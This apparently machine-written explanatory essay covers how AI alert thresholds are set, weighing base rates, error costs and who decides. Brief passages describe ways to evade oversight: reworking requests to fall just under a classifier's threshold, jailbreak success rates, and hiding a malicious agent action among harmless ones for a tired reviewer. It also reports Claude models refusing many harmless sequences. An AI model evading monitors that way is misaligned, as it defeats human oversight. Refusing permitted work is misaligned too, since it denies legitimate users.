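# Who Should Set the Alert Thresholds of AI Systems, and on What Evidence

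## What an alert threshold is and who could set it

An alert threshold is the score at or above which an automated system raises an alert. Many AI systems search a large stream of cases for rare ones, such as tumours among scans, stolen cards among payments, wanted people in a crowd, or threats among chatbot conversations. In many of these systems, a detector gives each case a score, and a higher score means that the case is more likely to be what the system is meant to find. Software then compares the score with a fixed threshold. Whoever sets the threshold also decides which people bear which errors, because a higher threshold misses more real cases, while a lower one puts more people under suspicion or sends more of them for tests they did not need.

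The Apple Watch has a feature that looks for undiagnosed high blood pressure. According to Apple (2025), an optical sensor records a minute of blood-flow signal roughly every two hours, a model scores each recording for the risk of hypertension, and the software averages the scores over 30 days. If the average passes the threshold, the wearer gets a notification.

Scores often look like probabilities, but Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini (2018) caution in *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* that they need not be. Scores are *calibrated* if they match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of the cases scored 0.2 turn out to be what the detector is meant to find. Without calibration, a threshold of 0.6 may correspond to different probabilities on different systems.

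An alert is also separate from any action taken in response. Apple's alert goes to the wearer, who may or may not see a doctor. An email filter usually acts on its own alert, moving the message to a junk folder without human review. When a police camera matches a passer-by to a watchlist, an officer decides whether to stop the person. Scantamburlo and colleagues separate the algorithm's output from the "consequential decision" that a human usually makes after consulting it.

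### The four outcomes

Each case either is or isn't a *true case*, meaning one that really is what the detector is meant to find, and it either raises an alert or doesn't. The table below shows the four combinations for a made-up example. A company scans one million chatbot conversations, 10 of which are true cases (say, a user who is seriously planning violence). The detector catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else.

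| | True case (10) | Not a true case (999,990) |
|---|---|---|
| **Score at or above the threshold: alert** | Caught: 9 | False alert: about 1,000 |
| **Score below the threshold: no alert** | Missed case: 1 | Rightly left alone: about 998,990 |

The first column of this table gives the *sensitivity*, the share of true cases that raise an alert, here 9 in 10. The second column gives the *false-positive rate*, the share of other cases that raise an alert, here 1 in 1,000. (Medical papers often report *specificity* instead, which is 100% minus the false-positive rate.) The top row gives the *precision*, the share of alerts that are true cases, here 9 out of about 1,009, or roughly 0.9%. In medicine, this is called positive predictive value. The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are true cases, here 1 in 100,000.

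With a 90% detection rate and a 0.1% false-positive rate, this detector produces about 111 false alerts for every true one. Overall accuracy is nearly useless for judging a detector when true cases are rare. This one classifies 99.9% of the million conversations correctly, but a program that never raised an alert would classify 99.999% correctly.

### Why most alerts are false when true cases are rare

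The reason is counting. True alerts can only come from the 10 true cases, and false alerts come from the other 999,990, so even a tiny fraction of the second group swamps nearly all of the first. In general:

precision = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

An alert from the example detector multiplies the odds that a conversation is a true case by 900 (90% divided by 0.1%). That is strong evidence, but the odds started at 1 to 99,999, so the alert raises them to only about 1 to 111.

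People commit the *base-rate fallacy* when they judge an alert by the quality of the detector and ignore how common the event is. Axelsson (1999) concluded that the false-positive rate limits software for detecting intruders on computer networks more than sensitivity does, and that this rate would have to fall to around 1 in 100,000, which he thought might be unattainable. The company in the chatbot example needs about the same rate. With nine true alerts in a million conversations, it can have only nine false ones if half its alerts are to be true.

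A defence's precision depends on both the attack rate and the false-positive rate, and a change in one can offset a change in the other. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of 100,000 interactions and a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of harmless interactions. If 1% of the interactions are attacks, the defence makes 900 correct interventions and 990 mistaken ones, for a precision of 47.6%. If only 0.1% are attacks, it makes 90 correct interventions and 999 mistaken ones, and precision drops to 8.3%. Reducing the false-positive rate tenfold would bring precision back to 47.4%.

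The effect turns up between groups of users of one product, too. Apple's feature cleared its US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration, in September 2025, and the University of Utah's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch's Ability to Detect Undiagnosed High Blood Pressure* (2026) reports what its alerts would mean across the US population. For adults under 30, an alert raises the probability of hypertension from 14% to 47%, so slightly more than half of the alerts are false. For adults of 60 and over it goes from 45% to 81%. The watch and the threshold are the same. The absence of an alert changes its meaning as well: a young wearer who gets none has a 10% chance of hypertension, an older one 34%. (These are modelled figures, and one can reproduce them by applying Apple's overall error rates to every age group. Apple itself found that the watch catches more true cases in older users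 and also raises more false alerts, so the real gap could be somewhat different.)

A search for rare cases can still produce mostly true alerts, as live facial recognition in London shows. Cameras scan passers-by, and software compares each face with a police watchlist. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were true, a precision of 99.5%. The false-positive rate was 0.0003%, or about 1 in 300,000, based on the more than three million faces reported in the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. That rate was low enough for nearly all alerts to be true despite a base rate of only about 7 watchlisted people per 10,000 faces (a minimum, since it counts only those whom the system recognised).

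British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at London railway stations and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to a newspaper report that the campaign group Big Brother Watch reposted as *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The rate of false alerts per face scanned was about the same as the Metropolitan Police's, but the precision was zero. A single alert is too little to judge a system by, and the count doesn't show whether wanted people stayed away from the stations or walked past unrecognised. One false alert in 330,000 faces can be a success or a failure, depending on how many wanted people passed the cameras.

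### What moving the threshold does

Lowering the threshold keeps every existing alert and can only add more, in practice both true and false ones. Raising it can only remove alerts, again of both kinds. Suppose that in the chatbot example a lower threshold raises sensitivity to 100% and the false-positive rate to 1%. The company now catches the tenth true case but also gets about 9,000 more false alerts. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the *cost ratio*, the cost of a missed case divided by the cost of a false alert. The next section turns this ratio into a rule.

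The polygraph is a well-studied example from outside AI. The National Research Council produced *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) after the US Department of Energy asked for a scientific review of lie-detector tests for staff in sensitive jobs. The council's committee imagined screening 10,000 employees, including 20 serious security violators, with a test more accurate than any polygraph is likely to be in the field. At a "suspicious" threshold, the test catches 16 of the 20 violators but also marks about 1,600 loyal employees as deceptive. A "friendly" threshold spares most of those employees, but the National Academies' announcement of the findings, *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002), says that tests set that way miss most major violators and still flag some truthful people. The committee used a simple statistical model and warned readers not to take its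 exact numbers literally, though it expected the orders of magnitude to hold.

Engineers plot this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows a detector's sensitivity and false-positive rate at every possible threshold. Each detector has its own curve, and setting the threshold selects a point on it. A better detector can reduce both missed cases and false alerts, as the National Research Council notes, but someone still has to choose a threshold unless the detector is perfect.

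People often compare detectors by a single number, the area under the curve (AUC). AUC includes neither the base rate nor the threshold in use, so a hospital or police force cannot use it to work out how many of its alerts will be true. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) criticizes the major validation studies of pretrial risk tools, which US courts use in deciding whom to release before trial, for typically reporting AUC and rarely reporting precision at the threshold in operation. Leaving out precision can reverse a choice between products. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared a single detector of AI-generated images with an ensemble that combined several. With 1% of images AI-generated, the single detector's precision was about 57% and the ensemble's about 13%, because the ensemble's false-positive rate was 9.4 times as high. The paper advises practitioners to derive thresholds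 from their own base rate.

### The machine's threshold and the reviewer's bar

When a human reviews the alerts, they apply a second threshold, which is how convincing a case must be before anything happens. This threshold may be a number or only a phrase in a policy. Suppose that reviewers at the chatbot company read all 1,009 alerts, recognise eight of the nine true cases and dismiss 99% of the false alerts. They then pass on 8 true cases and 10 false ones. Precision rises from 0.9% to about 44%, largely because the alerts they reviewed were already 900 times richer in true cases than the original million conversations.

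The reviewers also dismissed a true case, in addition to the one the machine missed, which they never saw. The machine's threshold therefore limits which cases the whole process can catch, and the reviewers' bar can only remove cases from that set. False alerts do some harm even when a good reviewer dismisses them. In this example, about 990 people came to no further harm, but a stranger read their conversations.

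Different organisations often set the two thresholds. Apple chose the value at which its watch sends a notification, but hypertension itself is diagnosed from blood-pressure cuff readings, using a threshold from a guideline of the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association (an average of 130 systolic or 80 diastolic at home, in Apple's study). In other cases one organisation sets both. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), a log of its facial recognition operations, shows a threshold of 0.64 at every deployment, and the force says that trained officers review every alert before anyone acts on it. At Oxford Circus on 12 February 2026, the system scanned about 41,000 faces and raised nine alerts. All nine were correct, but six led to no action, two to an arrest and one to some other outcome. The log has no column for missed cases.

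### Developer, deployer and oversight function

Three kinds of body could set a threshold. The *developer* is the organisation that builds the system (called the "provider" in the EU's AI Act). The *deployer* is an organisation, such as a hospital or a police force, that uses the system on its own cases. An *oversight function* is a body separate from those who build or run the system, such as an internal risk office, an auditor or a regulator.

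Apple, as the developer, set the threshold for its watch's hypertension alerts. It drew the ROC curve from its development data and picked a point that favoured few false alerts while still notifying a significant portion of people with hypertension, accepting that the watch would miss the rest. In its validation study of 1,863 people, the feature had a specificity of 92.3% and a sensitivity of 41.2%, meaning it missed more than half of true cases.

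A deployer can set the threshold, as organisations do with office email. Microsoft scores bulk mail from 0 to 9 according to how many complaints the sender attracts, and each customer organisation sets the threshold in its own anti-spam policy. The default is 7, so Microsoft keeps some influence over organisations that never open the settings. A strict preset uses 5 and quarantines messages instead of sending them to the junk folder. Administrators can simulate how much mail a different value would catch before changing it. Letting users of a system choose the threshold is attractive because some can tolerate more false alerts than others. Thorat and Caines (2025), in *DACTYL*, a study of detectors for AI-written text, point out that a company cleaning its training data can tolerate many false alerts, while a plagiarism checker would want a higher threshold because its false alerts affect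 students.

Bowel cancer screening in the UK is the oversight example, although it involves no AI. A laboratory measures the blood in a stool sample, and a reading above a threshold leads to further tests. The UK National Screening Committee, which advises on screening but does not run the programme, recommended a lower threshold in 2018 (*More sensitive bowel cancer screening test implemented in line with UK NSC recommendation*, 2026). England is now lowering its threshold from 120 micrograms of haemoglobin per gram to 80 and expects to finish by March 2028. Modellers at the University of Sheffield estimated that the change would produce 36% more positive results and find 663 more cancers a year, and NHS England (2026) plans for 35% more screening colonoscopies. Scotland has used 80 from the start. A person with a reading of 100 is therefore referred for further tests in Scotland, but not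 in England until the change reaches their local screening centre.

Developer and deployer are often separate organisations. British Transport Police, for instance, runs facial recognition software from the Japanese company NEC (Public Sector Executive, *British Transport Police launch six month live facial recognition trial*). This separation makes it harder to share information. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025), which examines the mass screening of travellers, argues that producers and deployers need to communicate better about how many false alerts a low base rate will cause. But one company can hold both roles, as OpenAI does when it scans conversations on its own chatbot. OpenAI also sets the bar for a *referral*, a company's decision to pass a user's case to the police on its own initiative. That bar came under scrutiny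 after the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada.

The remaining questions are who should set a threshold and what they must show to justify it. The National Research Council held that elected officials or their designees are best placed to make the trade-off in security screening, because it rests on value judgments that science can inform but not settle. In British facial recognition, police forces set the threshold themselves. Liberty Investigates' *Live facial recognition cameras may become 'commonplace' as police use soars* found that no law directed them on it at the time. College of Policing guidance told them to set the threshold with care and to keep the false alert rate "to an acceptable level". The second question is what evidence could show that a level is acceptable, and to whom.

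## How base rates and error costs determine a threshold

The acceptable level of false alerts depends on what the alerts achieve. We can use decision theory to calculate the threshold that causes the least total harm if we can estimate how likely each case is to be a true one and how bad a missed case is compared with a false alert.

### The expected-cost rule

Take a case that has probability p of being a true case. An alert on it is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of alerting is 1 − p times the cost of a false alert. Leaving the case alone is a mistake with probability p, so the expected cost of silence is p times the cost of a missed case. Alerting is cheaper when

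(1 − p) × cost of a false alert < p × cost of a missed case

Dividing both sides by the cost of a false alert leaves only the cost ratio, R, and rearranging gives the rule:

alert when p > 1 ÷ (1 + R)

If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a missed case is 9 times as bad as a false alert, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 300 times as bad, about 0.33%. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a general version of this rule and points out that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably genuine.

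The rule also works in reverse, so a cost ratio can be calculated from a threshold. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) describes a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were 20% or more. He is implicitly treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

The cost of a missed case should include only the harm that an alert would have prevented. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a heart drug that cuts a patient's risk of a cardiac event by a tenth but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. For a patient with a 10% risk, the drug lowers that risk by one percentage point, which equals the risk of the side effect, so the threshold for treatment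 is 10%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. Similarly, if the police could prevent only one in five of the attacks they were warned about, the cost of missing a planned attack would be a fifth of the harm the attack does.

R can also differ from case to case within one system. In Elkan's illustration, refusing a genuine card payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20, approving a fraudulent one loses the full amount, and approving a genuine one earns 2% of the amount. The bank should therefore refuse a $50 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 23%, but a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%.

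### Where the base rate enters

The base rate doesn't appear in the rule because p already contains it. The detector's score multiplies the starting odds (1 to 99,999 in the chatbot example) by a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more common that score is among true cases than among other cases. A calibrated probability is the result of that multiplication, and anyone who then marks it down because true cases are rare is counting the rarity twice. If the scores are not calibrated, the base rate has to go in explicitly:

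alert when the likelihood ratio > (1 − base rate) ÷ (base rate × R)

With R at 300 and a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the company should flag a conversation only if its score is more than 333 times as common among true cases as among others. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the required ratio falls to 33.

On a ROC curve, the likelihood ratio of a borderline score is the slope of the curve at that point. An example in the National Academies' *Appendix D* uses this to set the threshold for a disease that 10% of people have, weighing a false positive at 0.05 years and a true case at 0.5 years. The best threshold is where the slope is 0.90. Because this is below 1, doctors should act even on some results that count slightly against the disease. Such a result lowers the patient's probability of disease from 10%, but with a 10-to-1 ratio between the two weights, acting is justified as long as the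 probability stays above 9.1%.

Leaving out the base rate can make a threshold wrong by orders of magnitude. Analyse-it's *decision threshold*, a help page for a statistics program, gives a formula that weighs sensitivity against false positives using costs alone, which is correct only if half of all cases are true. With R at 300, the chatbot company using this formula would demand about 100,000 times less evidence than it should. Philosophers have argued that values should influence how much evidence to demand in scientific inference, and Kaivanto and Steel (2019) hold that nobody can set such a threshold without base-rate information.

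A score is also calibrated only for a particular base rate. Elkan says that detectors are commonly trained on data with an altered proportion of true cases, and gives a formula for converting the resulting probabilities to another base rate. Suppose a detector calibrated on a set in which half the conversations are true cases gives a conversation a probability of 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1. In a stream where only 1 in 100,000 is a true case, the same evidence gives odds of about 1 to 1,010, a probability of 0.1%. With R at 300, the company should leave that conversation alone. The correction assumes that only the proportion of true cases differs between the two places, and that true cases look the same in both.

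### Choosing between two settings

Suppose the chatbot company can choose between two thresholds. Setting A, from the earlier example, catches 9 of the 10 true cases in a million conversations and raises about 1,000 false alerts. Setting B, a higher threshold, catches 6 and raises about 100. The table shows the total error cost of each, counting each false alert as one unit.

| Cost ratio R | No alerts at all | Setting B | Setting A |
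|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 140 | 1,010 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,100 |
| 200 | 2,000 | 900 | 1,200 |
| 500 | 5,000 | 2,100 | 1,500 |

Moving from B to A adds 900 false alerts and 3 catches, or 300 false alerts for each extra catch. A is therefore the better setting only if R is above 300. B is better if R is between about 17 (its 100 false alerts divided by its 6 catches) and 300. If R is below about 17, neither setting is worth running.

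At R = 200, the company should choose setting B over setting A, even though A is better than no detector and averages about 111 false alerts per catch, fewer than the 200 the company would accept. B makes six catches at about 17 false alerts each. A makes the same six and three more, but those three add 300 false alerts each, which is too many. The company should therefore base its choice on the marginal alert, the one that a slightly higher threshold would remove, rather than on the average. A precision target has the same weakness as the figure of 111, since precision is an average over all alerts.

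The result agrees with the expected-cost rule. Setting A flags 903 conversations that B does not, and 3 of them are true cases, which is 1 in 301, or 1 ÷ (1 + 300). A real detector has many possible settings, and the company would keep lowering the threshold until the next few alerts were true only 1 time in 1 + R.

If there were 100 true cases per million instead of 10, moving from B to A would catch 30 more cases for the same 900 extra false alerts, or 30 false alerts per additional case. A company with R at 100 should therefore switch from B to A, even though neither its detector nor how it weighs missed cases against false alerts has changed.

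Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured how much this kind of calculation helps. In their study, 28 language models voted on whether to accept items such as computer programs and factual claims, and the threshold was the number of votes required for acceptance. They estimated the models' error rates on half of the items and tested the thresholds on the other half. Choosing the threshold based on the costs of errors, instead of using a simple majority, cut the average loss from 60.25 to 52.50 on their scale. Allowing for the models' tendency to make the same mistakes cut it further, to 50.77. Both halves came from the same benchmarks and the researchers specified the costs, so the results show how much the method helps when its inputs are good.

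### Net benefit and decision curves

Medicine has a standard way of presenting this calculation, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They start from a *threshold probability*, the lowest risk at which a patient would choose treatment, and use it to calculate the *net benefit* of a test:

net benefit = (true alerts ÷ n) − (false alerts ÷ n) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Here n is the number of cases and t is the threshold probability. Since t ÷ (1 − t) equals 1 ÷ R, each false alert subtracts 1/R of a catch from the net benefit. With R at 200, setting B has a net benefit of 6 − 0.5, or 5.5 per million conversations, and setting A has 9 − 5, or 4. B has the same net benefit as a detector that catches 5.5 true cases per million conversations and raises no false alerts.

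A *decision curve* plots a model's net benefit against the threshold probability, alongside the curves for treating everyone and treating no one. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues drew one for a model predicting prostate cancer in 740 men whose doctors had recommended a biopsy because of a blood test. Of these men, 192 had cancer. Using the model had a higher net benefit than giving every man a biopsy at thresholds from about 10%, and higher than giving none a biopsy at thresholds up to about 90%. The researchers estimated that most men would choose a threshold between 10% and 40%. The model was useful across that range, so nobody had to settle on one cost ratio before adopting it.

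For rarer events, the relevant thresholds are much lower. *Identifying key risk factors for intentional self‐harm, including suicide*, a study of people prescribed opioid agonist treatment, plots thresholds from 0% to 0.6%. Its model outperformed screening everyone only at thresholds above 0.06%. A clinician who considers a missed case more than about 1,700 times as bad as an unnecessary screening would therefore do about as well by screening everyone.

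A decision curve isn't enough to determine the threshold, because each point on it uses a different cost ratio. *Machine Learning Models for Sepsis* defines the optimal threshold as the one with the highest net benefit. But with calibrated scores, net benefit never rises as the threshold probability goes up, because each false alert counts for more. Choosing the highest point therefore tends to select the lowest threshold on the chart, however harmful a missed case of sepsis is.

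### When the cost ratio is only a range

People can often agree only on a range for R, but that may be enough to make a choice. If the chatbot company believes R is between 50 and 250, it should choose B, and if it believes R is between 400 and 2,000, it should choose A. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg recommend a test if it has the highest net benefit across all reasonable preferences, and Li and Hai look for voting thresholds that remain best over a plausible interval.

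If R could be anywhere from 100 to 1,000, neither setting is best throughout. The company could average the costs over that range, but the result depends on how it weights the values. If it treats every value of R as equally likely, the average R is 550 and A is better. If it treats every threshold probability in the same range as equally likely, low values of R get more weight, the average falls to about 257 and B is better. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) use the second kind of average in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* and consider it the least structured choice, though they also derive a version that spreads the weight differently. It may be easier for the company to decide directly whether one more catch is worth 300 more false alerts, since it needs that answer but not an exact value of R.

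The range also affects which detector to buy. Flores and colleagues note that guidelines disagree about how high a woman's risk of breast cancer must be to justify preventive treatment with tamoxifen. Their thresholds run from 1.66% to 3%, which correspond to values of R from about 59 down to 32. Flores and colleagues trained one model to perform well around 2%. Of the four models they compared, it performed worst on average across all thresholds but best within the range doctors use.

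### Caps, staffing limits and minimum sensitivity

Many organisations set a threshold without stating a cost ratio, for example by capping the false-positive rate, raising as many alerts as staff can review, or requiring a minimum sensitivity. Each of these rules still implies one. The table gives the values of R for which the selected setting would have the lowest total cost. It also adds setting C, the looser one from the previous section, which catches all ten true cases with about 10,000 false alerts.

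| Rule | Setting it selects | Implied R, 10 true cases per million | Implied R, 100 true cases per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate of at most 0.01% | B | 17 to 300 | 1.7 to 30 |
| At most 1,100 alerts per million for staff to review | A | 300 to 9,000 | 30 to 900 |
| No missed cases | C | Above 9,000 | Above 900 |

A cap on false positives is attractive because an organisation can check it using only harmless cases, which are plentiful. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a study of monitors that read the internal activity of AI agents, uses a cap because its experiments did not measure the costs of false alarms. The alternative it gives is to state the benefits and costs explicitly. But the same cap implies a different ratio between the cost of a missed case and the cost of a false alarm when the base rate differs. If two organisations apply the same cap and one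 has ten times as many true cases, it is acting as if each missed case mattered a tenth as much as the other organisation's cap implies.

An alert is useful only if someone reads it, so staffing limits matter. But if traffic doubles and the number of reviewers stays the same, the threshold has to rise, and the company behaves as if missed cases had become less serious. The cost ratio can still help it decide whether to hire more reviewers. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) recommends varying the review budget and plotting the best performance at each level, which shows how much additional review would improve performance. In the chatbot example, reviewing about 900 more alerts catches three more cases, so the extra review is worthwhile if R is above 300 and the cost of a false alert includes the reviewers' time.

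Hiring can't lift some limits, such as the number of intensive-care beds. In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, Singh, Shah and Vickers calculate the net benefit a hospital can achieve when resources are limited. They found that taking the limit on intensive-care beds into account changed the best strategy. Letting the hospital convert surgical beds for very high-risk patients recovered some of the lost benefit, but with a higher penalty for each false positive.

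A common way to respect a staffing limit is to flag a fixed share of cases, such as the top 1%, instead of every case above a fixed probability. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, compared two such policies, both adjusted to the analysts' backlog. With half the analyst capacity, flagging a share of recent payments gave a loss share of 39.9%, compared with 31.4% for the probability threshold. The share-based policy flagged a set proportion of payments each hour, however likely they were to be fraudulent, and more alerts expired before anyone reviewed them. This policy did better only when the detector's scores saturated and no longer worked as probabilities.

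*Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2018) compares ways of deciding which cases to flag by averaging losses over a wide range of costs. One model ranked cases well but scored poorly on a measure that penalises bad calibration. Its expected loss was 0.510 with a fixed threshold of 0.5, 0.328 when the threshold was set according to the costs, and 0.188 when the share of cases flagged was set that way. A second model ranked cases less well but scored better on the calibration-sensitive measure. Its expected loss was slightly lower when the costs determined the threshold (0.231) than when they determined the share flagged (0.248). Flagging by rank is therefore a reasonable fallback when an organisation trusts the order of its scores but not their values.

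A minimum sensitivity places no limit on false alerts. The last true cases are usually the hardest to separate from harmless ones, so requiring a system to catch every case implies a very high cost ratio. In the example, catching the tenth case adds 9,000 false alerts. If there were only one true case per million, the same requirement would imply that a missed case is at least 90,000 times as bad as a false alert. A policy can also combine a stated cost ratio with an unstated one. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) sets a threshold for computer-security alerts by the expected-cost rule, then adds a safety rule that also escalates uncertain alerts just below it. For those alerts, analysts are acting on a higher cost ratio than the one they stated.

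### Catastrophic losses and unequal errors

Very large losses from missed cases can push the rule towards flagging everyone. If the chatbot company decided that a missed case was a million times as bad as a false alert, the threshold would be one in a million, which is below the base rate. The company would then flag every conversation unless the score lowered the odds of a true case at least tenfold. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which studies when an AI agent's actions should go to a human for approval, reports a similar result. It treated missing an action that should have been blocked as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and the policy with the lowest expected loss was to escalate everything. The paper acknowledges that this ratio was chosen and that it drove the result.

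An expected-cost calculation treats a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths as equal to one certain death. Someone who thinks a society should give up more to avoid the possible catastrophe than to prevent the single death is objecting to the method of adding up costs, so a more accurate estimate of p won't settle the disagreement.

Adding up costs also ignores who bears them. Suppose a system meets a cap of 0.1% on its overall false-positive rate. It could do so with a rate of 0.05% for nine-tenths of the population and 0.55% for the remaining tenth, so that people in the smaller group would be 11 times as likely to face a false alert. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* distinguishes an overall cap from one that every group must meet. It reports results by group but does not claim to control them, because several of its groups contained too few examples. A cap for each group would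 usually raise the total cost, and how much to pay for more equal treatment is a value judgment that R does not contain. (Who may choose R itself is a question for a later section.)

Errors can also fall on individuals more or less by chance. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 101 versions of a model to predict reoffending, each on a different sample of the same data. For nearly a quarter of the people in the test set, the versions split almost evenly on whether the person would reoffend. Average error rates for different racial groups were still fairly close. The expected-cost rule needs one probability for each person, but whether these people landed above or below the threshold depended on which sample the developer used.

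### Alert fatigue

So far, each false alert has had a fixed cost, but when people review the alerts, that cost depends on how many there are. Reviewers who see mostly false alerts take longer to reach the true ones and are more likely to dismiss them, a problem known as *alert fatigue*.

The rule can also account for human review. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) considers when a person should check a field that software has read from a financial document. Checking is worthwhile if the probability of an error is greater than r + c ÷ L, where r is the chance that an error remains after review, c is the cost of the review and L is the loss from an error. If a check costs $1, an error costs $50 and 1% of reviewed fields are still wrong, staff should check any field with more than a 3% chance of being wrong.

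Because reviewers tire, both r and c rise with the number of cases under review. *Queue & AI* (2026) models the effect on c. Each additional review makes the rest of the queue wait longer, so reviewers should be more selective when the queue is congested. They should be less selective when errors are serious or review is effective. The best threshold depends on the workload, which depends on the threshold, so an organisation has to solve for the two together.

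Reviewer fatigue could reverse the choice between A and B. Suppose reviewers recognise 95% of the true cases among the 106 alerts from setting B, but only 70% of those among the 1,009 from setting A. B then leads to 5.7 recognised cases and A to 6.3, so A produces 1,500 extra false alerts for each extra recognised case, instead of 300. If recognition under A fell to 60%, A would lead to only 5.4 recognised cases, fewer than B, and no cost ratio could justify choosing it.

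*Oversight Has a Capacity* found this kind of reversal in a simulation where the reviewer starts out perfectly reliable but makes more mistakes as the workload grows. Escalating more actions helped up to a point and then backfired. The evidence is thin because all the paper's experiments use the same 125 actions and the decline in reliability is an assumption. The paper also considers an attacker who buries a malicious action among harmless ones, hoping a tired reviewer will approve it without looking closely. A low threshold makes this easier because more of the harmless actions reach the reviewer.

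## The case for the developer

The main argument for letting developers set thresholds is that the expected-cost rule needs a probability for each case, and usually only the developer knows how to turn a score into one. AI companies' misuse classifiers, which scan chatbot traffic for requests such as help with weapons, are a good test of this argument because the companies control the thresholds and have published some of the error rates.

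### What the developer knows about the score

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, screens conversations for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system the company built for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A *probe*, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, scores every exchange. About 5.5% of traffic scores high enough to go to a second classifier, which uses more compute. The system then combines the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe's, and compares the result with a threshold.

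The probe was trained on the internal activity of one model, so a new Claude model needs a new probe, whose scores may not mean what the old ones did. A customer who had set a threshold on the old scale would have to choose a new threshold after every update, without the data needed to choose it.

Error rates can differ widely even between models from one developer. *BioFirewall* (2026) gave three Claude models a set of toxin and harmless biological sequences to screen, and counted how often each refused to engage. Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% of the toxins and 6.6% of the harmless sequences. Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% and 37.6%, and Haiku 4.5 refused none of either. A customer that moved from Opus to Sonnet would see almost six times as many refusals of harmless work. (A refusal is not the same thing as an alert from a detector with a known threshold, but a customer faces the same problem with both.)

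A detector can also fail on cases that a customer never thought to test. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. One existing design, trained only on short prompts, missed about 10% of harmful requests in short prompts and 88% of those in very long ones. Adding long prompts to the training data cut the miss rate on very long prompts to 1.3%, but training then cost 22 times as much. A customer that had tested the original probe only on short prompts would not have known that it missed most harmful requests in very long ones.

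Developers also see rare cases from many customers. If 1 conversation in 100,000 is a true case, a customer with 20,000 conversations a year will see one every five years on average, which is far too few to estimate sensitivity. A developer with 100 million conversations would have about 1,000. Developers can also pay people to search for misses. Anthropic's testers made about 198,000 attempts to get past the Sonnet 4.5 system and found one serious weakness.

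### Harm to outsiders and the case for secrecy

If someone uses a company's chatbot to get help with a weapon, the victims will probably be strangers to that company. The company has to deal with every false alert but suffers almost none of the harm from a missed case, so its own cost ratio is close to zero, and the expected-cost rule would have it raise hardly any alerts. Even if most of the developer's customers chose responsibly, a person looking for such help would need only one customer with a loose setting, so the least careful customer would determine how well everyone else is protected. This argument is much weaker for a spam filter, where a bad setting mostly harms the organisation that chose it.

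Anthropic took this approach with Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026 with checks on biology and offensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, the checks are "deliberately conservative" and put robustness first, so harmless technical work sometimes triggers them. Anthropic decides which requests are blocked. It tells customers to set up a fallback that passes those requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and lets them choose how the fallback runs.

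The need for secrecy is another reason for developers to keep control of thresholds. Someone who knows where a threshold is can rework a request until it falls just below, and even seeing which requests raise alerts helps them avoid detection. Anthropic at first hid one of Fable 5's safeguards, a restriction on using the model to develop other frontier AI systems, which it estimated would affect 0.03% of traffic. After complaints, it made the safeguard visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Its developer account, in a statement reposted in Hacker News' *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, warned that visible safeguards are easier to work around and that keeping them robust would mean more false positives until the classifiers improved.

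If Anthropic is right, hiding a safeguard reduces false alerts. But people wrongly flagged by a hidden safeguard don't know they have anything to appeal. A company can also report how many harmless requests it blocks without revealing its threshold.

### What companies publish about their errors

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, a post from early 2025, reports that the company's first classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to extract forbidden answers from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals rose by a statistically insignificant 0.38 percentage points on traffic from Anthropic's Free and Pro plans. The sample was 5,000 conversations, according to NeuronFeed's *Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block 95% of AI jailbreak attempts*, so the rise amounts to about 19.

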